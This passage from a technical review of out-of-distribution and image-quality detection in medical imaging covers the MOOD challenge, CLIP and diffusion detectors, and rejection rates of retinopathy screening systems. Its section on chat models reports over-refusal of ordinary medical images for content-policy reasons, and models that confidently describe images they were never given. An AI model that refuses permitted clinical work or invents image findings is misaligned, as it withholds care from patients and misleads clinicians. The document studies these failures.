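Teams in MOOD receive scans without apparent abnormalities and build a detector that scores new scans. There is no segmentation or classification task. *MOOD 2020* (Zimmerer, Full and colleagues, 2022) reports on the first edition, which provided 800 brain MRI scans of healthy young adults and 550 abdominal CT scans of people aged 50 or over. Teams submitted their software without seeing the test scans.

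The organisers made most of the anomalies by altering normal scans and added a few natural ones.

| Extent | Type | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Inserted pictures | A gorilla drawn into the scan |
| Local | Disease | Added tumours or lesions |
| Local | Corruption | Changed contrast, shuffled pixels |
| Global | Destruction | Missing slices |
| Global | Alteration | Heavy blurring |
| Global | Medical condition | Rare natural conditions |
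| Global | Mild corruption | Slight deformation |

Shuffling pixels within a region leaves the histogram unchanged except for small resampling effects, so this anomaly is a practical version of the two-scan example.

The challenge ranks entries by average precision. For each possible threshold n, precision P(n) is the share of flagged scans that are abnormal, and recall R(n) is the share of abnormal scans that the detector flags:

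AP = Σ (R(n) − R(n−1)) · P(n)

The absolute values of average precision are hard to judge, because random scores would give roughly the share of abnormal scans, which the organisers kept secret. The 2020 winner, which had learned to find patches blended in from other people's scans, reached 0.962 on brains and 0.874 on abdomens. The same team also won the task of marking the anomaly within each scan, but with only 0.449 and 0.394. Leaving out neural networks did not help here. A linear method much like Residual, applied directly to voxels, tied for last of eight, with 0.800 and 0.770 for whole scans.

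The typical entry detected global anomalies more easily than local ones. For some types of destruction and corruption, the best entries caught 95% of the abnormal scans while flagging almost no normal ones. For most local and medical anomalies, doctors would have had to inspect more than half of the scans to find 95% of the abnormal ones. Zimmerer and colleagues call the clinical relevance of the easy cases debatable, because they mostly imitate failed scans and damaged files that a trained doctor would spot quickly.

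When the organisers placed an artificial sphere in a scan, most entries detected it better the further its brightness was from the middle of the range. Other researchers have argued that anomaly detectors often amount to brightness thresholds. Zimmerer and colleagues doubt that this is true of all methods, particularly the winner.

The 2022 edition, however, strengthened the suspicion. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022), an earlier preprint on the histogram detector, reports that the detector came second at scoring whole scans. The detector ignores where voxels are, so it could hardly have ranked that high unless many of the anomalies changed the overall distribution of brightness. The preprint also reports that a rebuilt version of the winning entry reached an AUROC of only 56% on the preprint's own CT tests. The same team developed the histogram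 detector and ran this comparison, so the result is not independent, but the gap between the two methods is large.

Entrants may also have learned to find the kind of artificial defect the organisers used. *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge* (2023) describes a 2022 entry trained on synthetic anomalies and validated on other synthetic anomalies. In the tests by Vasiliuk and colleagues, MOOD-1 did best on the local damage that most resembled its training task, and on MRI it mostly failed to detect stripes and movement.

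The organisers have since changed the test. According to their design document, *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge 2024*, methods from 2020 to 2023 often struggled with clinically relevant anomalies. The new design adds more of these anomalies and scores detectors on whole abnormal objects instead of single pixels. The team SubmitSomething won in 2024 for the second year in a row, according to *Team wins awards at MICCAI 2024* (2024) by NHR@FAU, the computing centre that supported the team. The latest edition was part of the September 2025 programme of MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing.

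### Separating fundus photographs from everything else

*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares two classifiers on fundus photographs. One is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The other uses 100 decision trees to combine 39 hand-designed measurements of each image. These measurements cover brightness, colour and texture, differences between centre and edge, the shape of the bright region, and overall properties such as the share of black pixels.

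The study uses 61,143 public images, 45,909 for training and cross-validating both systems and 15,234 for external testing. Its outliers include brain MRI, X-rays, dental and skin photographs, endoscopy, and other types of retinal image. Both systems reached an AUROC of 100.0% at every resolution. The table gives external accuracy and the time per image on an ordinary processor, including model loading.

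| Resolution: measurements / network | Accuracy, measurements (%) | Accuracy, network (%) | Time, measurements (ms) | Time, network (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full / 512 × 512 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 396 | 229 |
| Half / 256 × 256 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 119 | 197 |
| Quarter / 128 × 128 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 50 | 188 |
| Eighth / 64 × 64 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 31 | 183 |

At the lowest resolution, the measurements were slightly more accurate and about six times faster. But loading took 173 of the network's 183 milliseconds. A clinic that keeps the network in memory would need about 10 milliseconds per image for the network and 16 for the measurements, plus the time to open the image. The measurements are still easier to explain, because the decision relies mostly on whether the bright region is round, the corners are dark and the texture is smooth.

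High accuracy is weak evidence that the filter is safe, because only 597 of the external images are fundus photographs and a system that rejected everything would be 96.1% accurate. An accuracy of 98.5% means about 229 errors. Since the AUROC is almost perfect, a badly placed threshold must have caused nearly all of these errors, and they must be either mostly rejected fundus photographs or mostly accepted images of other types. If they were all fundus photographs, the filter would have rejected 38% of the images it should have kept.

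The external test is also not fully independent, because the paper lists the same skin and colonoscopy collections in both the internal and external data. More importantly, both systems learned from labelled outliers, so they are closer to the binary classifier of Cao and colleagues than to a detector for images nobody anticipated. The measurements would probably accept a blurred fundus photograph, because it is still round with dark corners and a smooth texture.

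### What easy outliers are good for

A high score on far outliers may show only that the images differ in brightness, colour or format. Vasiliuk and colleagues therefore recommend running simple methods on a benchmark before drawing conclusions from it. If a histogram separates the outliers perfectly, the same result from a learned detector is no evidence that it recognises an unfamiliar disease, though it may still have used something better than brightness. In their tests, most of the learned detectors did not do well on the same outliers as the histogram did.

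This limits what we can conclude from many of the best results on medical images. For instance, UIOS detects OCT scans almost perfectly, but a simple colour check might do about as well. Entropy's failure on the same scans is more informative, because it shows that a confidence-based score can miss even an obvious mismatch.

Developers of clinical systems have a good reason to keep these tests. The fundus study, whose authors work for VUNO, a company with commercial software for fundus photographs, notes that photographs of the outer eye and even chest X-rays can enter a fundus system by mistake, though it does not report how often. A doctor would notice at once, but an automatic system may produce a diagnosis before any doctor looks. Catching such images with little computation is worthwhile even if it involves no understanding of disease.

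A simple statistical check and a learned detector can also work in sequence. *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes a MOOD entry that first searches the histogram for unusual peaks, caused by objects of uniform brightness, and passes only the remaining scans to a neural network. A benchmark could likewise report how many outliers a simple filter catches, then score learned detectors on the rest. On CT scans from other scanners, that would leave 88% of the outliers for the learned detector.

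The histogram detector rejected usable scans from a new MRI scanner. To avoid this, a hospital would have to set such a filter to flag only much larger differences in brightness. That setting can work if the filter is meant to catch wrong body parts and damaged files.

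## Detectors built on pretrained image-text and diffusion models

Most of the detectors described so far use the in-distribution set to define what a familiar image looks like, even when their network started from ImageNet weights. The histogram detector, for instance, can only compare a new scan with its training scans. A detector built on a large pretrained model can also use what that model learned from other images, so it may need few or no in-distribution images. Its behaviour then depends partly on data that the hospital did not choose.

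### Scoring an image against class names

Maximum concept matching (MCM), a zero-shot score that researchers used with CLIP on Pascal VOC, can be applied to medical images by changing only the class names. The model computes the cosine similarity between an image and a phrase for each class, such as "a fundus photograph showing diabetic retinopathy", and a softmax turns these similarities into probabilities. The score is one minus the highest probability. The example below uses three made-up images, two class names and a softmax temperature τ of 0.01.

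| Image | Similarity to "normal" | Similarity to "diabetic retinopathy" | Top probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy eye | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Eye with an unlisted disease | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Photograph of a cat | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The unlisted disease matches both names about equally well, so its top probability drops and a suitable threshold flags it. The cat matches neither name but gets the lowest score of the three, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the similarities. Scoring by the highest similarity itself would easily flag the cat but would barely separate the two eye images. With only two names, changing τ cannot change how the images rank, which is also why temperature scaling made no difference in two-class X-ray tests.

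### Medical image-text models on eyes, tissue and X-rays

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested MCM and several alternatives on medical images. The general-purpose models were Meta CLIP, trained on general web images, and BioMedCLIP, PMC-CLIP and UniMed-CLIP, trained on biomedical images and text. The specialist models were FLAIR for eyes, QuiltNet for tissue and MedCLIP for radiology.

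| Known classes | Semantic shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fundus photographs: normal, diabetic retinopathy | Macular degeneration, glaucoma | Ultra-wide-field photographs |
| Lung tissue: benign, adenocarcinoma | Squamous cell carcinoma | Colon tissue |
| Chest X-rays: normal, pneumonia | COVID-19 pneumonia | CT scans |

All three tasks used 300 ImageNet photographs as far outliers. The covariate column is debatable, since colon cancer is a different disease from lung cancer, and Hong and colleagues call a CT scan given to an X-ray model a contextual shift.

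The team then compared scores using the model that best recognised the known classes in each field. Their own contribution was layered prompts, which describe the diagnostic criteria, the lesion's appearance, the scan type and the body part as well as naming the class. The last column adds LoCoOp, an existing method that learns its prompts from examples, here 50 per known class. All values are AUROC in percent.

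| Model | Outliers | Highest similarity | MCM | MCM, layered prompts | LoCoOp, layered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR, eyes | Semantic | 40.3 | 53.9 | 66.7 | 74.1 |
| FLAIR, eyes | Covariate | 42.8 | 42.4 | 87.7 | 62.4 |
| FLAIR, eyes | ImageNet | 73.8 | 76.4 | 82.4 | 88.3 |
| UniMed-CLIP, X-rays | Semantic | 44.0 | 53.7 | 71.1 | 77.9 |
| UniMed-CLIP, X-rays | Covariate | 62.5 | 75.9 | 82.5 | 82.9 |
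| UniMed-CLIP, X-rays | ImageNet | 47.2 | 62.9 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| QuiltNet, tissue | Semantic | 60.9 | 55.9 | 63.0 | 69.5 |
| QuiltNet, tissue | Covariate | 38.1 | 39.8 | 37.5 | 49.9 |
| QuiltNet, tissue | ImageNet | 83.2 | 51.9 | 59.3 | 66.7 |

Plain MCM was only slightly better than guessing at detecting new diseases in all three fields. Layered prompts raised its AUROC by 7 to 17 points without any training. With about 300 images in each group, chance alone could move an AUROC by four or five points, so the gains on eye images and X-rays are fairly reliable, while the gain on tissue images is less certain.

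The same prompts lowered UniMed-CLIP's score for rejecting everyday photographs from 62.9% to 35.1%. A simpler version of the prompts gave 13.3%, so the detector nearly always rated an ImageNet photograph as more familiar than a chest X-ray. Ju and colleagues observe that some medical models put natural photographs into a single class with high confidence, much as in the cat example. Their table shows that the fullest prompts improved the tissue model on ImageNet by about 7 points over plain MCM, although they write that these prompts also severely degraded it.

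Meta CLIP, by contrast, could not classify the medical images, but it separated ImageNet photographs from them with an AUROC of 99%. Ju and colleagues think its limited medical training leaves the two kinds of image far apart in its feature space. A clinic could perhaps use a general model to filter out stray photographs before they reach a medical model, although the study did not test this combination. But a general model that can't distinguish a healthy eye from a diabetic one is unlikely to detect a disease that is new to the medical model.

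MCM with prompts uses no images from the target collections, although FLAIR and the other models were pretrained on many medical images. LoCoOp needs labelled examples of the known classes, but its results barely changed with the number of examples.

### Following an image towards noise

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. A common detector adds noise to an image, restores it with the model and measures the difference between the original and the restored image, on the assumption that out-of-distribution images are restored less accurately. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) point out that these images may be restored equally well or even better. They combine the reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive the network's intermediate features are, and report an average AUROC about 6 points above the strongest competing methods.

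Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, skip the reconstruction. Their detector moves an image towards pure noise in five steps. At each step t the network looks at the partly noised image x(t) and estimates the noise in it, ε(t). The score combines the sum of these estimates with the sum of their rates of change:

s = ‖Σ ε(t)‖³ + ‖Σ dε(t)/dt‖³

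Here ‖v‖³ is the sum of the cubed absolute values of the entries of v. The first term reflects the overall direction of the path and the second how much it bends, and both should differ between images from different distributions. The detector then fits a smooth curve to the scores of familiar validation images and flags an image whose score would be rare among them, whether unusually low or unusually high.

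The team trained one diffusion model for colour images on PathMNIST, a set of about 90,000 small tissue pictures, and another for grey images on TissueMNIST. They applied these models to six collections. Near outliers came from held-out classes of the same collection, and far outliers from the other collections.

| In-distribution collection | Near-OOD AUROC (%) | Far-OOD AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
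| Blood cells | 89.6 | 95.6 |
| Skin | 77.3 | 99.1 |
| PathMNIST | 92.1 | 96.6 |
| TissueMNIST | 64.6 | 99.9 |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 86.8 | 100 |
| COVID-19 | 89.3 | 70.7 |
| Average | 83.3 | 93.7 |

Models trained from scratch on each collection averaged 77.8% on near outliers and 98.3% on far ones, so the pretrained model was better at detecting near outliers but worse on far ones. On blood cells, a model trained from scratch needed about 10,000 healthy images to approach the pretrained one. The pretrained detector uses a new collection only to obtain the curve of scores for familiar images, which makes it attractive for a small hospital. It takes 55 milliseconds per image, about 17 times faster than the reconstruction detector in the same comparison.

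The choice of pretraining images mattered a great deal. These are near-OOD results for two of the collections, again as AUROC in percent.

| Diffusion model trained on | Blood cells | Pneumonia X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 59.7 | 45.6 |
| Blood cells | 88.6 | 73.8 |
| PathMNIST | 89.6 | 86.8 |
| All colour medical collections together | 77.5 | not given |
| All grey medical collections together | not given | 59.7 |

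A model trained on photographs was close to useless for separating diseased from healthy images of the same kind. Meta CLIP's 99% came from a test on far outliers, so the two results are compatible. More variety in the medical training data also made results worse, and Abdi and colleagues suspect that mixing collections blurs the path differences that reveal near outliers. The pneumonia column needs some caution because the paper's text says that grey images used the TissueMNIST model, while this comparison lists the same 86.8% under PathMNIST.

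### An image-text branch beside Mahalanobis distance

Image-text matching can also serve as one half of a detector. Yue, Treanor and colleagues (2026), in *DBMF*, combined it with an ordinary image classifier for endoscopy. Their text branch learns to match images with phrases of the form "a photo of normal" plus a class name. Its score is the sum of the similarities to all the other classes minus the highest similarity. The vision branch computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. After putting both on the same scale, the detector adds them:

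S = S(text) + ω · S(vision)

Both branches of DBMF were trained on normal images from the two collections used for testing, Kvasir-v2 and GastroVision, with images of disease or treatment treated as outliers. This makes DBMF the most heavily tuned of these detectors. It also suits a different job from screening inputs to a disease classifier, because it should flag every diseased image, including those showing diseases the classifier was trained to recognize.

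The table compares it with two earlier methods on the same type of transformer network. NERO, from 2025, uses how relevant each neuron is to the output.

| Method | Kvasir-v2 AUROC | Kvasir-v2 FPR95 | GastroVision AUROC | GastroVision FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 94.50 | 21.86 | 75.68 | 81.43 |
| NERO | 92.73 | 18.96 | 82.03 | 76.74 |
| DBMF, text branch only | 92.28 | 34.52 | 82.12 | 63.96 |
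| DBMF, vision branch only | 92.09 | 22.86 | 82.51 | 60.51 |
| DBMF | 94.55 | 18.40 | 85.84 | 51.90 |

DBMF's gain over existing methods is negligible on Kvasir-v2 and large on GastroVision. Even on GastroVision, it accepts about half of the diseased images as normal when it accepts 95% of the normal ones. The vision branch accounts for much of the GastroVision improvement without the text. Yue and colleagues copied the results for the earlier methods from the NERO paper and describe no separate validation set for choosing ω, so the real lead may be smaller.

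None of the tests by Ju, Abdi, Yue and their colleagues included a set of images too poor to use. Ju and colleagues name low image quality as an example of covariate shift, but their covariate sets contain a different camera, organ or type of scan instead. *KLIP* (2026) uses a diffusion model trained on healthy CT scans to reconstruct images from incomplete CT measurements, and marks places that look foreign as it does so. Incomplete data are its normal input, and the anomalies it has to flag are synthetic tumours.

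### Chat models given the wrong kind of image

A multimodal chat model answers questions about an image in text. It normally doesn't provide an OOD score, so the closest equivalent to an OOD flag is a reply describing a problem with the image or a refusal to answer.

Chat models can be good at spotting the wrong type of image when the question makes it easy. Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities*, paired 250 questions with images of an unrelated type, such as an electrocardiogram in place of a CT scan. GPT-4o handled 99.2% correctly and Qwen3-VL-8B 98.8%. The medical models did worse, with 86.0% for MedGemma-27B, 52.4% for MedGemma-4B and 4.4% for LLaVA-Med. The questions are multiple-choice, so the models probably had to pick an option that names the mismatch, which is easier than objecting unprompted.

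In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,852 yes-or-no questions about findings on chest X-rays, then replaced every X-ray with the same cat photograph or the same image of random noise. Gemma-4-26B declined 86% of the questions with the cat and 45% with the noise. When it did answer, it said "No", as did Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B. If the question is whether a cat photograph shows pneumonia, "No" is literally true, but software that stores the answer would record a clear chest. LLaVA-Med answered "Yes" to every question, whatever the image.

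For comparison, an ordinary classifier built on a pretrained X-ray network reported the finding as present in 84.0% of the cat trials and 76.6% of the noise trials, so the best chat model was much safer than a classifier with no detector. However, the trials used only one cat image and one noise image, so these percentages are weak evidence of how the models would respond to other photographs or other kinds of noise.

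Whether a model declines to answer also depends on how the image is wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, pathology, documents and video frames. Each question came with a blank image, an image from another domain, or a different image from the same domain. The unmodified models answered as if the image were valid in 45% to 88% of cases. The researchers then trained the models to decline when given such images. The table gives percentages, averaged over four training runs, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had the lowest rate before this training.

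| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image treated as valid | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Image from another domain treated as valid | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Wrong image from the same domain treated as valid | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Valid image declined | 2.6 | 14.8 |

The before-training values may be too high, because the automatic judge flagged more answers than human reviewers did. No OOD detector in this report could solve the problem in the third row. Another patient's chest X-ray is in-distribution for a chest X-ray model, and only its mismatch with the question shows that it is the wrong image.

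Ahmed and colleagues also tried a separate gate built on SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP. On one training run, the gate and the trained model each let 6% of invalid images through and rejected more than a quarter of valid ones. The trained model answered 45% of the valid questions correctly, against 38% with the gate, which can only discard answers and not improve them.

### Missing, blank and degraded scans

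Commercial models often describe images they have not been given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images that were not attached. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When repeatedly asked to diagnose missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or no diagnosis. This means a failed upload could lead to a diagnosis of a disease such as melanoma.

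A model may also mention the problem and answer anyway. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) replaced the scan with a blank image in 60 questions from an Italian medical examination. The model remarked on the blank image in 35 cases but declined to answer in only four to six. It may have answered because the written case description often contains enough to suggest a diagnosis.

The wording of the prompt can considerably change how often a model declines to diagnose an unsuitable image. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) reports a test on 200 skin images with the main lesion covered. MedGemma-4B declined to diagnose 12% of them when asked for a direct answer, but 72% when asked to describe the image first. A clinic could easily adopt that change, though it would need to check how many intact images the model then declines as well.

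Blank, noisy and masked images only roughly resemble a scan ruined by blur or movement. The largest study of degraded scans, *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), tested 40 chat models on seven types of medical image with 18 kinds of degradation. Three radiologists set the strength of each degradation so that a diagnosis remained possible, and the team discarded images that had lost the features needed to make one. As degradation increased, accuracy fell but confidence, measured by how consistently a model gave the same answer to a repeated question, stayed high. Consistency is therefore a poor way to detect a bad scan. But every question was multiple-choice and could still be answered, so the study does not measure whether a model would decline to interpret an unreadable image.

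Ahmed and colleagues come closer by testing blur. As they blurred valid images more strongly, the share that their trained model declined rose from 29% to 63%. The model had been trained to decline blank and wrong images but not blurred ones, so some of this behaviour carried over to degraded images. However, the starting rate of 29% is high for valid images, and not all of the images were medical.

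Refusals on ordinary scans make any of these rates hard to interpret. In *Do LLMs Have 'the Eye' for MRI?*, GPT-4o refused to answer for 28% of 35,711 brain MRI slices after three attempts, while Grok and Gemini answered for every slice. In *An Exploratory Study*, which used the versions available in May 2025, Gemini declined all 16 urological images and Copilot declined four. The researchers attribute these refusals to the platforms' content policies rather than to the images. A model that refuses all medical images because of such a policy would get a perfect score for declining unreadable scans, and that score could drop to zero if the company changed the policy.

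## Unusable images in clinics and in surgery

Most of the field evidence on unusable images comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy. Several automatic graders give no diagnosis when they score a photograph's quality as too low. This has the same effect as an OOD flag, because a person then has to see the patient or take another picture. Reports from clinics show how often this happens and whom it affects.

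### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes at check-ups and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, whose reply can take up to ten weeks. Google Health equipped 11 clinics with a deep-learning system that could in principle give a result within ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses who used the system. They describe a tension between the image quality the model requires and the quality that clinics with few resources can produce.

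The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's 2020 report on the study, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Its developers had trained it on high-quality photographs and, to protect its accuracy, set it to reject any image below a certain standard. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or could not take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected picture showed a healthy eye. They sometimes spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted. Editing is risky because it can make a picture look acceptable without restoring the detail a diagnosis needs.

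Retakes were also slow. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, and one nurse told the researchers that her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

The rejection rate doesn't show whether the quality threshold was too strict, because some of the rejected pictures may have been unreadable to a specialist too. Google's team considered letting nurses use judgment in borderline cases and changing the model to work better on imperfect images. Either change would mean fewer journeys for patients, but would also let through more pictures that the model might classify wrongly.

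A larger Thai study of the system, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), reports that 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%) received a referral because of retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, poor eyesight or an ungradable image. Because the total combines these reasons, it gives only an upper limit on how many people had to travel because of a bad photograph.

### Rejection rates in a trial and in routine use

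Rates elsewhere range from almost zero to a quarter of patients. IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system authorised by the US regulator. In its approval trial, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), it produced a result for 96.1% of participants. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) ran IDx-DR and a second product, RetCAD, on the same photographs from 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre.

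*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked 4,537 photographs from Google's ARDA system after it had screened more than 600,000 people. The table also includes two smaller studies from 2025. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested the AI-3 system at a community health centre in Moga, India, and *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* tested EyeArt in the Retisalud screening programme.

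| System and setting | Rejected by the system | Unreadable to human graders |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, approval trial | 3.9% of participants | not given |
| IDx-DR, German diabetes centre | 25.5% of patients | 23.4% of patients |
| RetCAD, same German patients | 7.0% of patients | 23.4% of patients |
| ARDA, 45 sites in India | 20.9% of photographs | 13.1% of photographs |
| AI-3, Moga | 0.6% of eyes | 7.3% of eyes |
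| EyeArt, Retisalud | 0.2% of photographs | 0.2% of photographs |

The German figures leave out another 98 patients (5.7%) of whom the staff could not get any photograph.

IDx-DR failed more than six times as often in Germany as in its approval trial. The trial enrolled people with no history of retinopathy, and its camera operators followed a standard training protocol. The German patients had lived with diabetes for 17 years on average, and the staff did not dilate their pupils, which makes the back of the eye harder to photograph. Small pupils can't be the whole explanation, because the EyeArt study didn't dilate pupils either, used the same model of camera as nearly all of the German examinations, and had only 4 unusable photographs out of 1,996.

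The rates also differ in what they measure. IDx-DR needs four photographs per patient. If one bad photograph makes it reject a patient, and photographs fail independently, a failure rate of only 8% per photograph would produce the German result. In reality, failures cluster because a cloudy lens spoils every picture of that eye.

Comparison with human graders is a better way to judge whether a threshold is sensible. In Germany, an ophthalmologist could not read the photographs of 401 patients, close to the 438 that IDx-DR rejected, so IDx-DR's threshold was probably not too strict. ARDA was stricter than human graders, rejecting 947 photographs to their 596, so at least 351 of its rejections were photographs that a specialist could read. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers chose this setting to give the diagnostic model better images, and that each institution could change it.

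AI-3, by contrast, rejected too few eyes. Human graders found 50 eyes in Moga ungradable, and AI-3 rejected only four of them. It accepted the other 46, including all 21 eyes with a cataract, a clouding of the lens that hides the retina. Its accuracy on those 46 eyes is unknown because the graders had no diagnosis to compare with its answers.

RetCAD also seems lenient. It gives each photograph a quality score from 0 to 100 and recommends rejection below 25. Poschkamp and colleagues asked an ophthalmologist to rate the photographs of 260 eyes. The photographs that the ophthalmologist called uninterpretable scored 32 on average, so RetCAD would accept a typical unreadable photograph.

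### Who gets no result

Unusable photographs are more common among the patients who most need screening. ARDA rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger people. Brant and colleagues suggest that this is because older eyes are more often cloudy and their pupils open less fully.

The German data show the link with disease directly. Of the 1,716 patients, 313 had moderate or severe retinopathy. IDx-DR gave a result for only 183 of these and correctly identified 165. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that it finds, can therefore take two values:

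165 / 183 = 90.2% of the diseased patients with a result

165 / 313 = 52.7% of all the diseased patients

The published counts imply that 42% of patients with moderate or severe disease had no result, compared with 31% of the others. Both figures include patients with missing photographs. Studies often exclude patients without a result, which removes a larger share of the sicker patients. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites an earlier review in which about 31 studies had excluded ungradable images from their results.

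The 52.7% figure understates how well the system would perform in a well-run clinic, because it counts every patient without a result as missed. If the clinic sends all of those patients to an ophthalmologist, IDx-DR misses only 18 people with moderate or severe disease, two of them severe. However, Poschkamp and colleagues calculate that 900 of the 1,716 patients would then need an appointment, 571 of them only because the system had no result.

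RetCAD gives a severity score for every photograph, including the ones it recommends rejecting. With the manufacturer's thresholds, it would refer 369 patients but miss 13 severe cases. The researchers then lowered the referral threshold to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 5. With this threshold, RetCAD would refer 766 patients and miss two severe cases. IDx-DR would also miss two, but would require 134 more appointments.

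So refusing to diagnose poor photographs may not be the best policy if a cautious diagnosis can still triage some of the patients. The evidence is tentative, because the team chose and tested the new threshold on the same patients, and they warn that it may not suit other populations. The threshold also results in referrals for 41% of the patients who have photographs, which makes high sensitivity easier to reach.

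### Training a quality classifier

Developers usually train a separate network to recognise poor photographs. It is an ordinary classifier that predicts quality grades instead of diseases, so it needs many examples of bad images. *Evaluation of Retinal Image Quality Assessment Networks in Different Color-spaces* (2019) introduced the best-known public set, EyeQ ("Eye-Quality"). Its 28,792 photographs come from EyePACS, a large collection from many cameras and clinics. EyePACS also supplied training images for ARDA.

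Two experts looked for blur, uneven lighting, low contrast and artefacts. They graded a photograph "Good" if it had none of these faults and clearly showed all signs of retinopathy. They graded it "Reject" if even an ophthalmologist could not give a full and reliable diagnosis from it, or if it did not show the optic disc (the head of the optic nerve) or the macula (the centre of the retina). They graded photographs between these two levels "Usable". The counts come from *A Dark and Bright Channel Prior Guided Deep Network* (2020).

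| Grade | Training photographs | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 8,347 (66.5%) | 8,470 (52.1%) |
| Usable | 1,876 (15.0%) | 4,559 (28.1%) |
| Reject | 2,320 (18.5%) | 3,220 (19.8%) |

A typical classifier starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet and gets a new last layer with three outputs. The loss for each training photograph depends on the softmax probability p of the grade that the experts chose:

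−log p(expert's grade)

Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. The 2019 paper's own model, MCF-Net, runs three such networks on three versions of the same photograph and combines their results. One version uses the usual red, green and blue values. The other two, HSV and Lab, separate brightness from colour, which probably makes bad exposure easier to detect.

Two successors from 2020 add knowledge about what a good photograph looks like. *A Deep Retinal Image Quality Assessment Network with Salient Structure Priors* (2020) builds on the requirement that the main retinal structures be clearly visible. The other, listed as GuidedNet in the table's source, uses dark and bright channels, which are the lowest and highest colour values in the area around each pixel.

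The share of bad images depends heavily on the collection. For GuidedNet's second test, an expert graded 2,560 photographs from a set made for disease classification and rejected 127 (5%). In the EyeQ test set, 52% of images are labeled "Good", so a classifier that always gave that answer would be 52% accurate.

Whether a clinic accepts photographs of the middle grade affects how many it refuses more than most improvements to the network could. A perfect classifier would refuse 19.8% of the photographs in the EyeQ test set if it turned away only those graded "Reject", and 47.9% if it accepted only those graded "Good".

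The border between quality grades is partly a matter of judgment. Some photographs that the EyeQ experts rejected already had a retinopathy grade from EyePACS, so someone had evidently judged them clear enough to diagnose. Studies also differ in how they settle disagreements between graders. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026) counts a photograph as ungradable if its two graders disagree about whether it can be graded, which raises the ungradable rate.

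In *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026), a more recent quality check accepted 92.9% of gradable fundus photographs and rejected 90.5% of ungradable ones. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 photographs were ungradable, the check would reject about 91 of them and accept the other nine. It would also reject 64 gradable photographs, so about six in ten rejections would be correct.

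A quality classifier learns only the faults in its training set and, like any classifier, assigns one of its grades to every image, even an OCT scan. A clinic that wants to reject both blurred photographs and images of the wrong type therefore needs either an additional OOD detector or a single detector that can catch both.

Tests on everyday photographs are little help in choosing a detector for unusable images, because some of them, such as the "full-spectrum" tests of Zhang and colleagues, penalise a detector for reacting to blur. A detector that scores badly for this reason could suit an eye clinic that needs to catch blurred images.

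### Guiding a needle by its distance from the retina

In surgery there may be no time for a person to look at a rejected image. Jungo, Doorenbos and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery*, studied a robot that moves an injection needle inside the eye. An OCT probe in the needle points straight ahead and takes about 700 readings a second, each a single line of brightness values reaching 2.49 mm deep. A network finds the surface of the retina on each line, which gives its distance from the needle. If the network is wrong, the needle can injure the eye.

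The data came from four eyes from dead pigs, with about 900,000 lines per eye. The team used three eyes for training and validation and kept the fourth for testing. They grouped ten consecutive lines into one scan, which covers about 14 milliseconds. They trained the distance network on 14,700 scans in which they had marked the surface of the retina.

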